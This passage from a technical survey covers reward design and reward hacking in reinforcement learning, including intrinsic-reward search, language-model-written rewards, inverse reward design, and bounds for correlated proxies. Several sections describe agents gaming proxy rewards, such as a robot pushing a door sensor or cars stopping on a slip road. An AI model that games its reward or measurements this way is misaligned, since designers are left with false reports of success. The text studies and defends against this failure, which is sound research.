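*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) replaced exhaustive search with *genetic programming*, which maintains a population of small programs that each compute a reward from the state. It scores every program by the performance of agents that learn with it, drops the weaker programs, and makes new ones by altering or recombining the stronger ones. Niekum also published the method with Barto and Spector in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*.

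He tested it on the Hungry-Thirsty task. When the programs could use only the animal's hunger and thirst, the best one beat the best reward that Singh and colleagues had found by exhaustively searching a coarse grid of values. Adding the animal's two coordinates made the set of possible programs much larger. The search then lagged until about the tenth generation but ended with a slightly better reward. Adding two or four irrelevant random numbers slowed the search only slightly.

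These were early results on one small task. Genetic programming still needs new agents for every candidate reward, and a single score at the end of an agent's lifetime doesn't indicate which part of the reward to change.

### Policy Gradient for Reward Design

A designer who knows how the agent works can do better. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) introduced a method that improves the reward while a single agent is running. A planning agent turns its reward into behaviour by a fixed calculation. The method differentiates that calculation to find how a small change in each part of the reward would change the agent's choices.

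The agent reward is a weighted sum of features, R(o, a) = w · φ(o, a), where o is the observation, a the action, φ the list of features and w the list of weights. At each time step, the agent does the following:

1. It plans d steps ahead with its model T, which gives the probability of each next observation o′. The value of an action is Q_d(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) · max Q_{d−1}(o′, b), starting from Q₀ = R.
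2. It picks action a with probability μ(a) = exp(τQ(a)) / Σ exp(τQ(b)). This *soft policy* favours the best action, but its probabilities change smoothly when the values change. A larger τ makes it favour the best action more strongly.
3. It works out how each value depends on the weights. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the gradient ∇Q(a) is the discounted total of each feature that the agent expects to collect if it takes action a and then follows its best plan.
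4. It computes g = τ[∇Q(a) − Σ μ(b)∇Q(b)], the direction in which to change the weights to make the chosen action more likely. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the factor μ(b), apparently by a slip.)
5. It adds g to a fading record of recent choices, z ← βz + g, where β is between 0 and 1.
6. It receives objective reward r and updates the weights, w ← w + α(rz − λw). The λ term keeps the weights from growing without limit.

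Only the objective reward enters the last step. The agent plans with one reward and uses the other to correct it.

For example, suppose the delivery robot is at a junction, and one weight w, which starts at 0, is a bonus for turning right. The planner otherwise assigns both corridors the same value, so the robot turns right with probability ½. With τ = 100, g is then 100 × (1 − ½) = 50. Suppose the robot turns right and makes a delivery five steps later, and no choice in between depends on w. With β = 0.9, the record has faded to about 29.5. With α = 0.0003 and λ = 0, the delivery raises w by about 0.009, and the probability of turning right next time rises to about 0.71. A delivery after a left turn would have lowered w by the same amount. A single delivery may be luck, but over many trips w tends to rise if right turns lead to more deliveries.

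Sorg and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the weights converge to stable equilibrium points of an averaged version of this update. These points typically correspond to local optima of objective return, and a locally optimal reward can produce far less return than the best reward in the set. The theorem assumes a fixed model, a positive λ and a step size α that shrinks at a suitable rate. It doesn't strictly cover their experiments, which used a constant α and λ = 0. In two of the four experiments, the agent was also still learning its model.

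Three experiments used the worm corridors and the fourth used Acrobot:

| Experiment | Agent's limit | Runs per curve | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible worm | planning depth | 130 | 5,000 |
| Visible worm, model without inner walls | wrong model | 36 | 50,000 |
| Hidden worm | no memory in its model | 260 | 5,000 |
| Acrobot | planning depth | 80 | 50,000 |

When the worm was visible, adapting the reward raised objective return at every planning depth below 6. It made no difference at depth 6, where the agent could already plan far enough to reach any worm. (The earlier corridor experiment needed depth 8 because it counted steps differently.) A reward table with one number for every observation and action brought the agent close to the optimum at every depth. A more compact reward based on recency brought it close to the optimum faster at depths 3 to 5, but fell short at depths below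 3. In Acrobot, the agent that adapted its reward and planned six steps ahead did best.

The agents that adapted their reward had an advantage in tuning, because Sorg and colleagues chose the best α and β for each depth, and an agent with a fixed reward has neither parameter. With this many runs, the advantage probably explains little of the gain. But the tuning took many lifetimes, which weakens the claim that the method works within a single lifetime.

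At depth 0, the planner doesn't use its model and ranks actions by the reward itself, so the reward table is a policy. The method then reduces to OLPOMDP, an existing algorithm for improving policies. Sorg and colleagues prove that deeper planning doesn't shrink the set of policies that a full table can produce, because the reward can cancel out whatever the planner adds. This explains why, in their experiment with the wrong model, agents at every depth eventually reached the optimum. But the table had to correct the planner as well as guide it, and learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. The agent that didn't use the model learned fastest.

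### Learning agents and two-level optimisation

Changing a planner's reward changes its behaviour immediately, whereas changing a learning agent's reward affects its behaviour through updates to its policy. *Two-level optimisation* turns the two nested searches of the optimal reward problem into an inner loop that trains the policy and an outer loop that adjusts the agent reward.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, applied this to neural networks. One network, with weights x, chooses actions. A second, with weights w, produces an extra reward that the agent adds to the objective reward. Each round makes two updates:

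- x′ = x + α · (gradient of the combined return with respect to x)
- w′ = w + ε · (∂J/∂x′) · (∂x′/∂w)

Here J is objective return, and α and ε are step sizes. The second line uses the chain rule to multiply the effect of the policy on objective return by the effect of the extra reward on the policy.

They first added this extra reward to A2C, a standard learning algorithm, on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. The learned reward improved the score on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine of them. However, they plotted the best result from a search over up to 24 settings per game, while the ordinary agent kept its default settings. If each setting had five runs, selection alone could add up to about 1.1 standard deviations of a single run, according to the bound derived earlier for the winner's curse.

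Their test on five simulated robots is more convincing, because they didn't tune the method for each robot. The robots received their objective reward only once every 20 steps. Over ten runs each, the learned reward clearly improved the performance of four robots and made the fifth, Ant, worse. When the policy trained on the learned reward alone, it did about as well as with both rewards on three robots, worse on one and better on one.

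This method considers the effect of the reward on only one policy update. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, instead consider its effect on the fully trained policy. When training has converged, the average update Δ(x, w) is zero. If the designer changes w slightly, x has to shift to keep the update at zero, so

dx/dw = −(∂Δ/∂x)⁻¹ · (∂Δ/∂w)

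For example, if Δ = w − 2x, training ends at x = w/2, and the formula gives ½. The calculation needs only the end point of training, not a record of every step. For large networks, finding the exact inverse takes too much computation, so Gupta and colleagues approximate it.

The method is meant for a common situation in which the designer has an objective reward and a bonus that may or may not be a good idea. Its outer loop learns how much weight to give the reward and the bonus in each state. In a small grid, reaching the goal earned 100 and entering the centre cell earned a bonus of 50, so an agent could gain reward by circling through the centre. The method learned to turn the bonus into a penalty.

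They also compared three ways of using a bonus on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, and MountainCar, where it has to rock a car out of a valley:

| Task and bonus | Added directly | Used as a potential | Two-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, bonus for good actions | 498.9 | 8.98 | 487.2 |
| CartPole, bonus for bad actions | 9.04 | 500 | 475.5 |
| MountainCar, bonus for good actions | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
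| MountainCar, bonus for speed | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The two-level method was the only one that did well in all four cases, although it was never the best on CartPole. The poor results for potentials don't contradict the theorem of Ng and colleagues, because it covers potentials that depend on the state, and most of these bonuses depend on the action. The comparison has no agent that trained on the objective reward alone, so it shows how well each method protects against a bad bonus, but not how much the agent gained from having a separate reward.

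A teacher can also design the reward. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) studies teachers who already know the optimal policy, including some who adjust the reward as the learner's policy changes. Such a teacher doesn't have to search blindly for a good reward, but must already have solved the task. The thesis also includes a method for an agent to design its own reward as it learns, without a teacher.

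### Rewards written by language models

Gradient methods adjust the numbers in a reward whose form the designer has already chosen, whereas a language model can write the whole reward function as a program. *R²E* (2026) treats Eureka, a system from 2024, as the landmark for this approach. Eureka also searches by simulation. It asks a language model for a batch of reward functions, trains an agent with each, and returns the results to the model so that it can write better ones. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such methods often need human feedback or extensive search, and proposes breaking a task into short subtasks to make the reward simpler.

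Later systems try to use the training results more efficiently. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the candidates in a tree, where each new reward function builds on an earlier one, and uses a method related to the UCT planner to decide which branch to extend. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of reusable components, such as terms for speed or distance. It builds each reward as a weighted sum of components and returns to the previous pool if none of the new versions does well enough.

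Liu and colleagues compared their method with Eureka and RF-Agent on 17 simulated robot tasks, using the same language model for all three. The search budgets were nearly equal, at 80 training runs per task for Eureka and RF-Agent and 81 for MLREF. They then trained new agents with each chosen reward, using five seeds:

| | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven locomotion tasks | 2.135 | 2.625 | 3.288 |
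| Ten manipulation tasks | 0.664 | 0.651 | 0.708 |

On the locomotion scale, 0 is the score of an agent trained with a sparse reward and 1 is the score of an agent trained with a reward written by a human expert. All three methods therefore averaged more than twice the improvement that the expert's reward made over the sparse reward. This is a large gain from a separate agent reward, but an average of ratios can depend heavily on any task where the expert's reward barely beat the sparse one.

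Liu and colleagues report that MLREF improves on the best rival by 25.2% on locomotion and 6.6% on manipulation. The manipulation figure is fragile, because MLREF had the best score on only two of the ten tasks, and without the kettle task its average would be slightly below Eureka's. A rough 95% interval for MLREF's lead over Eureka, calculated from the published standard deviations and five seeds per task, includes zero (−0.03 to 0.12). Even this interval covers only the variation from retraining agents with the same reward. A new search might find a different reward, and the comparison tests only one chosen reward per method for each task.

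Each agent trained for 3,000 rounds during the search but 20,000 in the final test, so the search could favour rewards that help early and hinder later. The optimal reward in Fish-or-Bait likewise changed with the horizon. In tests on three tasks, versions of MLREF with a part removed often chose rewards that scored well in the search but poorly in the final test, the same kind of overfitting that Booth and colleagues found in people. Replacing the language model with the older GPT-4o lowered the average score more than removing any one part did, to 41% of the full system's.

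### The score in the outer loop

Each of these methods needs a trusted score to decide whether one agent reward is better than another:

| Method | What the outer loop tries to raise |
|---|---|
| Niekum | steps on which the animal is not hungry |
| Sorg and colleagues | objective reward at each step |
| Zheng and colleagues, on Atari | change in game score, clipped to between −1 and 1 |
| Gupta and colleagues | discounted objective reward |
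| Liu and colleagues | the benchmark's score for the task |

If the score is itself a proxy, the search optimises the proxy. A routine technical choice such as clipping can cause this. In the Atari experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the learned reward was optimised for a clipped score, which counted an event worth 100 points the same as an event worth 1 point, but the published results use the full game score. The clipped score seems to have been a good enough proxy on those 15 games.

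Some methods use scores that take less computation, because each true evaluation requires a training run. *EvoNav* (2026) designs rewards for robot navigation in three stages, and in the first it gives its language model correlation scores for the candidate rewards. Gao and colleagues add the language model's guess of how well a reward will work, because early candidates often score close to zero on the real task. They reduce the weight of this guess during the search. Liu and colleagues weight each reward component partly by how closely it follows performance during training. A component that merely rises as the agent improves would also get a high weight, but their system still uses the task score to choose the complete reward.

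LEARN-Opt, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), uses a language model to derive even the score from a task description. This saves the designer work but removes the independent check. If the model misunderstands the task, its reward and score can share the mistake, and the search will appear to succeed. The paper also found that the average candidate fails, so the system has to generate many and depends heavily on this score to choose among them.

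More computation doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot counts deliveries with a sensor on the office door. If some agent reward leads the robot to push the door back and forth, a thorough search is more likely than a brief one to find that reward. The designer will then see a record count of deliveries that didn't happen.

### Inverse reward design

The optimal reward problem assumes a limited agent and a designer who knows the objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the designer as limited and allows that they may have made a mistake in the reward. The agent therefore uses the reward it receives as evidence about the objective. This evidence applies mainly to the environments the designer had in mind when writing the reward.

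In one example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that must cross dirt paths and grass to reach a target. She never considers lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive in if it takes her reward literally.

*Inverse reward design* assumes that Alice was more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour, by her true objective, in the training environment:

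P(written reward | true objective) ∝ exp(c · V)

V is the true return the robot would earn in the training environment by following the reward Alice wrote. The number c measures her skill. At c = 0 she writes rewards at random, and at higher values she rarely writes a poor one. Bayes' rule then turns this model of Alice into a probability for each possible objective, given the reward she wrote.

The following numbers are invented to show the calculation in a simplified form. Each dirt cell costs 1. In training, the robot can cross 2 dirt cells and 4 grass cells, or take a detour over 9 dirt cells. Alice writes a reward that leads it to take the detour. The robot considers two possible costs for grass:

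- If grass costs 1, the grass route costs 6 and the detour costs 9, so Alice's reward is a poor choice.
- If grass costs 5, the grass route costs 22, so her reward is a good choice.

Suppose she could have written only two rewards, one for each route, and c = 0.5. She would choose the detour reward with probability 0.18 in the first case and 0.998 in the second. Starting from even odds, the robot assigns probability 0.85 to the penalty for grass being 5.

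Her reward contains no such evidence about lava. Neither training route crosses any, so her choice is equally likely whatever lava is worth, and the robot's beliefs about lava stay where they started. Suppose it thinks that a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. It now has to choose between a route with 4 dirt cells and 2 lava cells and a route around the lava with 10 dirt cells:

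| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −24 | −4 | +16 | −4 |
| Around it | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Alice's written reward gives lava a value of 0, so a robot that follows it literally drives through the lava. A robot that maximizes the average over the rewards Alice might have intended does the same, so uncertainty alone doesn't protect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which goes around the lava.

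The experiments on inverse reward design used grid worlds with 70% dirt and 30% grass in training, and 5% lava in the test. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also helped in a harder version, where the robot had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw measurements per cell. It did less well when the written reward depended on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

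In another version, two sensors gave the same readings for every type of ground in training, but only one of them read lava as the target. A reward that relied on either sensor would have worked equally well in training. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

The same caution would make the robot in the example go around the unfamiliar cells even if they contained gold, since its worst case would be the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a robot in this position should ask the designer. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point that counts as neutral, and their results depended on which one they chose. The method also requires a set of candidate objectives that includes something close to the true one, and the robot has to solve many planning problems to compare the candidates.

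The method also depends on how well Alice judged the training environment. Suppose the delivery robot bumped into people while its designer was testing its reward, but the designer kept the reward because the delivery count was high. The robot would then treat that choice as evidence that collisions don't matter much.

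## How a correlated reward comes apart from the objective

A sensor on the office door counts the delivery robot's deliveries almost perfectly, as long as the robot rarely opens the door without a parcel. The count becomes useless once the robot learns to push the door back and forth. Many proxy rewards similarly track the objective closely for the behaviour the designer had in mind, but fail when training changes that behaviour.

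### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this observation into a definition. It starts from a *reference policy*, some existing way of behaving, such as a typical human driver's or a language model's before reinforcement learning. Suppose the designer runs this policy for a long time and records both rewards at every step. The proxy is a *correlated proxy* if the correlation r between the two is above zero:

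r = average of [(proxy − its mean) / σ_proxy] · [(objective − its mean) / σ_objective]

The means and the standard deviations σ come from the same record. If the designer uses discounting, earlier steps get more weight in all of these averages.

Under one definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns a lower objective return than the reference policy. The proxy must correlate positively with the objective, which excludes rewards that never made sense as proxies, such as the objective with its sign reversed. A mediocre result doesn't count as hacking if it still improves on the reference policy. A weak reference policy therefore makes the test easy to pass. If a delivery robot's reference policy delivers only two parcels a day, almost any proxy will pass.

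Suppose that in 10,000 steps the reference robot makes 200 deliveries and twice bumps the door open by accident. The sensor gives a proxy reward of 1 on 202 steps, the objective reward is 1 on 200 of those steps, and the correlation between the two rewards is 0.995. A robot trained to maximise the sensor count could open the door on every second step and deliver nothing. Compared with the reference robot, its average proxy reward would rise from about 0.02 to 0.5 per step, and its average objective reward would fall from 0.02 to zero.

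The correlation of 0.995 was correct, but it was very weak evidence about empty door openings because there were only two of them. A correlation weights each state by how often the reference policy visits it, so errors in rarely visited states barely lower the correlation, and errors in unvisited states don't affect it. Training then moves the agent towards states with high proxy reward, including those where the proxy is high by mistake.

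The same is true of rewards learned from data. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the objective's variance, its correlation with the objective is at least 1 − ε. The error and the correlation are both computed on the reference policy's behaviour. A reward model can therefore have a tiny error in testing and still be badly wrong about behaviour that appears only later in training.

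### A floor under the objective

Correlation does give some protection if the agent's behaviour doesn't change too much. To see how much, let P and O be the proxy and the objective after standardising, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then splits into two parts:

P = r · O + √(1 − r²) · W

The remainder W also has mean 0 and variance 1, and it's uncorrelated with O on the reference policy's steps. Now average both sides over the steps of a new policy. Both rewards averaged zero before, so their new averages are gains, measured in standard deviations:

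proxy gain = r · (objective gain) + √(1 − r²) · (new average of W)

The designer can measure the proxy gain but doesn't know how much of it comes from W. Let μ be the share of time that the reference policy spends on each combination of state and action, and ν the new policy's share. Since W averages zero under μ,

new average of W = Σ (ν − μ) · W = Σ [√μ · W] · [(ν − μ) / √μ]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the first factor's summed squares times the square root of the second's. The first factor's squares sum to the variance of W, which is 1. The second factor's squares sum to a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the *chi-squared divergence*:

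χ² = Σ (ν − μ)² / μ

The new average of W is therefore at most √χ², which gives the bound that Laidlaw and colleagues prove:

objective gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r

Dividing by μ makes χ² very sensitive to rare states. Raising a state's share of the time from 1% to 20% adds 3.6 to χ², while raising it from 0.01% to only 3% adds 8.9. If the new policy visits a state that the reference policy never visits, χ² is infinite and there is no floor.

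For example, suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy gain is 1. The floor is 0.14 when χ² is 4, zero when χ² is about 5.3, and −0.34 when χ² is 9. The same proxy gain therefore guarantees a better objective return after a modest change in behaviour, but the return may fall after a larger one. For the robot that pushes the door, χ² is about 1,249 and the floor is −0.143 standard deviations. The actual change is the same to three decimal places, so the bound is nearly tight in this case.

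The highest possible floor falls as the proxy becomes less correlated, even though the formula divides by r, because the proxy gain can't exceed √χ². The floor is at most 0.63√χ² when r is 0.9, 0.27√χ² when r is 0.5 and 0.05√χ² when r is 0.1.

When the floor is negative, the correlation leaves open whether the objective return has fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that, for any r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves on both rewards but no policy has a floor above zero.

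### Training with a penalty

The bound suggests training the agent on the proxy with a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. The agent maximises

proxy return − λ · √χ², with λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²)

A higher correlation calls for a smaller penalty. If the agent ends up scoring higher on this expression than the reference policy, its objective return must also be higher.

Developers of language models already use a similar penalty. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a model trains on a reward learned from people's preferences, and a penalty keeps its answers close to those it gave before this training. This penalty is usually the *KL divergence* between the action probabilities of the original and trained models, which differs from the proposed penalty in two ways.

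A penalty on action probabilities compares the actions that the trained and reference policies take, not the states they reach. Small differences in action can add up to large differences in state. In one construction by Laidlaw and colleagues, an agent can leave a good state for a bad one, from which it cannot return. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reference policy that leaves with probability 1% per step spends about half its discounted time in the good state. A policy that leaves with probability 2% chooses almost the same actions but spends only about a third of its discounted time there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a very broad class based on action probabilities can guarantee that the agent's objective return stays at or above the reference policy's.

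Second, the chi-squared penalty grows faster than the KL penalty. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio ν/μ, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. If an answer has become 1,000 times more likely, the logarithm is only 6.9.

The agent can't compute the ratio directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to predict which of the two policies a step came from. When the network assigns a high probability to the new policy, the ratio must be high, and the agent loses reward for that step. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

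They tested it on five tasks. In the traffic task, the agent drives cars that join a motorway from a slip road. The objective is to keep journeys short, and the proxy is average speed, which the agent can raise by stopping on the slip road so that nobody on the motorway has to slow down. The pandemic proxy omits the political cost of restrictions, and the blood glucose proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes look watered from there. The last task is RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the objective.

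The table gives the median objective return over five runs, with chi-squared penalties in both penalty columns:

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
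| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | not tested |

In all five tasks, the proxy correlated with the objective under the reference policy, but agents trained on the proxy without a penalty did much worse than that policy. The penalty on visits prevented this in every task. With it, the agent closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and the agent trained on the objective in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. In the tomato world, it beat the agent trained on the objective. The reference policy there was itself trained on the objective, with some random actions added, so staying close to it probably gave the agent information that the proxy lacked.

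These results are for the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by objective return. A designer who needs a proxy usually can't choose it that way, and the choice matters. In the traffic task, the best strength gave a return of about −1,150, while a quarter of that strength gave about −54,000, almost as bad as no penalty.

In RLHF the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because the model gives one answer to each prompt and doesn't affect which prompt comes next. They are no longer equivalent when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, since its earlier actions then affect what it sees later. The RLHF experiment compares chi-squared and KL penalties. When another language model compared the answers with those from before training, the chi-squared runs won 52% to 54% of the time. The KL runs had a similar median, but one of the five won only 12%. One failure in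 five runs is weak evidence of a difference in reliability, though it's the sort of failure the theory predicts.

### The worst objective that fits the correlation

The designer needs a value for r to set the penalty, but can't measure r without knowing the objective. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume a value in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and consider every reward function with that correlation to the proxy. The agent maximises its return under the worst of them, much as the robot in inverse reward design planned for the worst reward Alice might have meant.

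The formula follows from splitting the objective instead of the proxy, as O = r · P + √(1 − r²) · V, where V is uncorrelated with P. If the proxy gain is g, then

objective gain ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

The difference from the earlier bound is the g² under the square root. Some of the change in behaviour is what raised the proxy, and that part can't also move the agent along V. With r = 0.9 and g = 1, the two floors compare as follows:

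| χ² | Floor from Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case over all such objectives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 9 | −0.34 | −0.33 |

Both floors are above zero exactly when g is greater than √((1 − r²) · χ²), so the newer formula can't certify any improvement that the older one doesn't. But the newer formula gives the exact size of the guaranteed improvement, so the two methods may still select different policies.

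On the same five tasks, the worst-case method achieved higher worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive on the true objective. The first result is expected because the method trains for worst-case return. A more informative test in the traffic and pandemic tasks used 1,000 randomly drawn objectives at each of several correlations. The worst-case agents had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

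Some of the improvement came from better estimation. ORPO's second network had too little training to recognise unfamiliar states, so the agent still visited some that the reference policy never reached. Training that network for longer, with ORPO's objective unchanged, reduced those visits and raised the worst-case return. The worst-case scores leave out any trajectory that enters such states, where the true worst case has no limit. Liu, Sun and Zheng separately report the share of time the agent spends in them.

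A second version assumes that the objective is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance between cars. This assumption rules out many implausible objectives and makes the worst objective easier to interpret. The advantage shrank when the objective included features that the agent had not trained with.

There is still no principled way to choose r. The values used in training, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, were selected by worst-case return. A designer can at least compute this criterion without the true objective, whereas ORPO's tests had no such criterion.

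### Reward hacking in more capable agents

The traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks come from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study of when reward hacking appears. They wrote nine proxies for four simulated tasks and trained agents of different sizes on each, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine, larger agents earned more proxy reward but a lower objective return:

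| Task | Objective | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | short journeys, gentle acceleration | too small a penalty for changing lanes |
| Traffic | the same | average speed in place of journey time |
| Traffic | the same | speed measured only near the junction |
| Pandemic | low economic, health and political costs | political cost left out |
| Blood glucose | low expected cost of treatment | health risk in place of cost |

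In all but the glucose task, the fall was sudden. In the traffic task, small agents joined the motorway and slowed it slightly, while agents above a certain size stopped on the slip road. Pan and colleagues call such a change a *phase transition*. A designer who tested only the smaller agents would have seen no warning in their scores. In the pandemic task, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many infections. This kept hospital use and average restrictions low but would have been politically damaging.

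They also checked whether the proxies were poorly correlated with the true rewards. For each pair of rewards, they measured the correlation over 30 runs of an agent from the first 1% of training, and again for the agent with the highest proxy reward. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive and remained high, though lower, for the trained agent, yet reward hacking still occurred. The most highly correlated pairs showed no hacking, however, and the one negatively correlated pair, which used average speed in place of journey time, showed the most.

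Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for that same traffic proxy, under a reference policy that imitates human drivers. The two findings are compatible because they come from different policies, and one is based on single steps while the other is based on whole runs. A proxy's correlation with the objective is defined only for a particular policy.

In the glucose simulation, the larger agents made the patient safer, but the extra insulin they gave, at $0.32 a unit, cost more than the emergency visits they avoided, at $1,350 each. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they took cost as the objective. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with health as the objective and cost as the proxy. Neither choice is wrong, but a designer who put the patient's health ahead of cost would call Pan and colleagues' result a success.

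The count of five also depends on the definition of capability. In the video game Riverraid, a proxy that underweighted smooth movement did no harm as agents grew larger, but longer training on the same proxy first raised the objective return and then lowered it.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of three detectors did well on some tasks but performed close to chance or worse on at least one. This fits the later finding that similar actions can lead to very different states.

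### When two rewards never conflict

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when there is a proxy that is safe however hard the agent optimises it. They call two rewards *hackable* if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic and 0 to the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the proxy also assigns 1 to the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking of any two sets of rooms.

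Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each never conflicts with them. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy does conflict with them, because it ranks the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

These safe proxies stop being safe if the robot can act at random. One of them ignores only the kitchen. A robot that cleans only the attic, with probability ½, earns 0.5 on average under both the proxy and the owner's reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 1 under the owner's reward and 0 under the proxy. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner prefers the second.

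Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises the return on one and lowers it on the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are allowed, including random ones, this is true only when the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. A policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. Unless the two returns rise and fall together or one is constant, some small change in these frequencies raises one return and lowers the other, and random policies make such small changes possible. The result still holds when only policies that score well on the proxy are considered. If the agent is restricted to a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable pair of rewards in which neither is constant and the two rank some policies differently.

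This standard is very strict, because a proxy fails if it ranks just two policies in the wrong order, even if training would never produce either. Some rewards that help the agent also fail. In Fish-or-Bait, the best agent reward for long horizons penalised eating worms, which the designer valued slightly, so the two rewards rank an agent that eats worms and one that eats nothing in opposite orders. The agent still did better with the penalty. Skalse and colleagues themselves suggest that learned rewards may be better as aids to learning than as specifications to optimise, which is close to the Michigan group's distinction between guidance and evaluation.

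*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead adopts Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which it describes as less strict. Under that definition, a proxy may conflict with the objective as long as optimising it doesn't make the agent do worse on the objective than the reference policy. The paper proves that its repaired rewards meet this standard under the assumptions of its theorem.

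### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

The three-state environment of Marklund and colleagues shows how small the error in a proxy can be. It has a common state with reward 0, a means state with reward −1 and an end state with a large reward M. The agent can stay or move. A move from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε. A move from the means state leads to the end state, and the agent always returns from there to the common state.

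Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer's proxy is correct except that it pays 5 at the means instead of −1:

| Policy | Proxy reward per step | Objective reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Reach the means and stay | 5 | −1 |

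A perfect maximiser of the proxy stays at the means forever, so its average objective reward is −1, the worst that any policy can get. Even a proxy reward of 1 at the means, a hundredth of the reward for the end, would be enough to keep it there. The harm depends on how hard it is to return to the end. If ε were 0.1, a round trip would take 12 steps and average 8.75 of proxy reward per step, so the agent would keep returning to the end.

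Under a reference policy that always moves, the correlation between this proxy and the objective is 0.998. That policy never stays, so if μ and ν cover combinations of state and action, χ² is infinite and there is no floor. But Laidlaw and colleagues show that when rewards depend only on the state, as they do here, the bound also holds with μ and ν as shares of time in each state. Staying at the means then gives a χ² of 101 and a floor of −0.20 standard deviations, so an agent with the matching penalty would score higher by continuing to move.

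Such a proxy can easily come from people's choices. Someone who compares two short clips of behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. The usual method of learning a reward assumes that the choice reflects only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and clips one move long, the learned reward then equals the long-run value of each state plus a constant. In the example, the learned reward would be about 97 higher at the means than in the common state, and about 99 higher at the end. The agent would have a strong reason to stay at the means and almost no reason to go on to the end.

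The same values would do no harm as a potential in the sense of Ng and colleagues, where the agent receives reward only for changes in value. The mistake is rewarding the agent for the value again at every step.

Longer clips would produce a mixture of reward and value, which can be just as harmful here. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their exact definition of such a mixture is probably too restrictive for real settings, and their theorem about slight errors covers only this environment.

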